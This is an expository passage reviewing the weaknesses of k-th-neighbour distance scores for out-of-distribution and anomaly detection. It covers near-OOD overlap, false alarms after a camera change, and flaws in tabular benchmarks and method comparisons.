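In Ghosal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the k-th-neighbour distance with ordinary training detected far collections much better than CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 18.50% against 58.34%.

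If the scores of normal and OOD images both followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, an FPR95 of 18.50% would mean that the average OOD score was about 2.5 standard deviations above the average normal score. An FPR95 of 58.34% would mean a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. The near-OOD images therefore get higher scores on average, but the two distributions overlap heavily.

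Changing the threshold doesn't solve this because, under the same assumption, a detector that accepted only 20% of the near-OOD images would flag about 28% of the normal ones. A detector that accepted only 20% of the far-OOD images would flag about 4.5% of the normal ones.

Other scores have the same difficulty if they use the same features. Hassan and colleagues found that Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a smaller gain than on far-OOD images. They think the reason is that the network gives images from the two collections very similar features. With DAVIS on ResNet-50, the relative reduction in FPR95 was about 8% on far-OOD images and 2.56% on near-OOD ones. (On Swin-B it was about 25% for both, so the features of some networks have more room for improvement.)

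An average over many OOD collections can hide this. If five of six collections are far-OOD, a detector can have an excellent average and still miss most images of a new but similar class. For users who mainly worry about new classes, the near-OOD results are more useful, even if they appear only in an appendix.

### A new camera

Neighbour distances can also be too sensitive. If a factory replaces its camera, the new images may differ slightly in colour or sharpness, even though the products are as good as before. The network's features then change a little for every image.

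Suppose normal images typically have a k-th distance of 0.50, and a threshold of 0.60 gives a false alarm rate of 5%. A new camera then shifts every feature vector by 0.40, in a direction in which the old images did not vary. The distance from a new image to each stored one grows from r to √(r² + 0.40²), so a typical normal image now has a k-th distance of 0.64, and the false alarm rate rises to more than half.

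With the threshold raised to 0.72, the detector would accept 95% of normal images from the new camera. But if the old camera is still in use on another line, the detector would miss any anomalies in that camera's images with distances between 0.60 and 0.72.

Adding images from the new camera to the reference set is a better remedy, but a few are not enough. Suppose k is 100, the features vary in 15 directions, and the factory adds one new image for every hundred old ones. The distance to the 100th neighbour among the new images alone is about 0.68, more than the 0.64 to the old images, so the additions barely help. Keeping a separate reference set for the new camera and reducing k to 1 brings the typical distance back to about 0.50, though a score based on one neighbour is noisier.

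This problem can be severe. In the radar experiment described earlier, removing artificial noise was enough to set off alarms for about half or more of the images.

Standard OOD benchmarks rarely measure such false alarms, because their normal test images usually come from the same source as the training images. A detector that flags images from every new camera can therefore still have a very low FPR95. To measure these false alarms, the user has to score harmless images from other cameras, sites or seasons and count how many the detector flags.

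### How far to trust the comparisons

Many tabular benchmarks are old classification datasets with one class labelled as anomalies. In the parkinson dataset, 147 of the 195 recordings (75%) are labelled as anomalies, and a neighbour score can't be expected to treat three quarters of the data as unusual. Bouman and colleagues also swapped the labels in three datasets after finding that the detectors did better that way. They argued that anomalies should be more varied than normal data, but they based the decision on the results.

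Other datasets contain too few anomalies to compare methods reliably. In smtp, 0.03% of rows are anomalies. According to Bouman and colleagues, Han and colleagues cut large datasets to at most 10,000 rows, which would leave about three anomalies in smtp, only one of them in the test set. Isolation forest and the k-th distance had almost the same AUROC on this dataset, 89.73% and 89.62%, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 1.24% for isolation forest and 66.70% for the k-th distance.

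Han and colleagues averaged only three runs. If each test part had a single anomaly, ranking it first in two runs and far down in the third would give about 66.7%. The k-th distance's entire apparent lead may therefore come from two data points.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues more generally that current benchmarks don't reflect how much anomalies differ between applications such as predictive maintenance and scientific discovery. It recommends testing methods on scenarios that represent particular applications and judging them by what each application needs. If that is right, a method's small average lead across fifty unrelated datasets is weak evidence that it would suit a bank.

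Differences in tuning also make results hard to compare. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reviews twelve popular methods and finds that earlier papers inconsistently chose settings, data splits and even the class to be detected. For neighbour scores, a result at the best k for each dataset can't be compared directly with one at a default k or with an average over many values of k.

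Another risk in OOD research is tuning a method on images like those in the test. Hassan and colleagues avoid this by choosing their settings without any OOD images. But they took their results for GEN, CADRef and several other scores from another paper, and ran the neighbour distance and the remaining baselines themselves. Small differences between the two sets of results may reflect different set-ups.

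Most of the large gains also come from researchers testing their own methods. Hassan and colleagues developed DAVIS and Catalyst, and Müller and Hein proposed the version of Mahalanobis distance that beat neighbour distances in their tests. Researchers have a strong reason to tune their own method well and less reason to tune its rivals. Han and colleagues and Bouman and colleagues set out to compare existing detectors, which makes their rankings more credible, but their comparisons cover mostly tabular data and none of the classifier-based scores.
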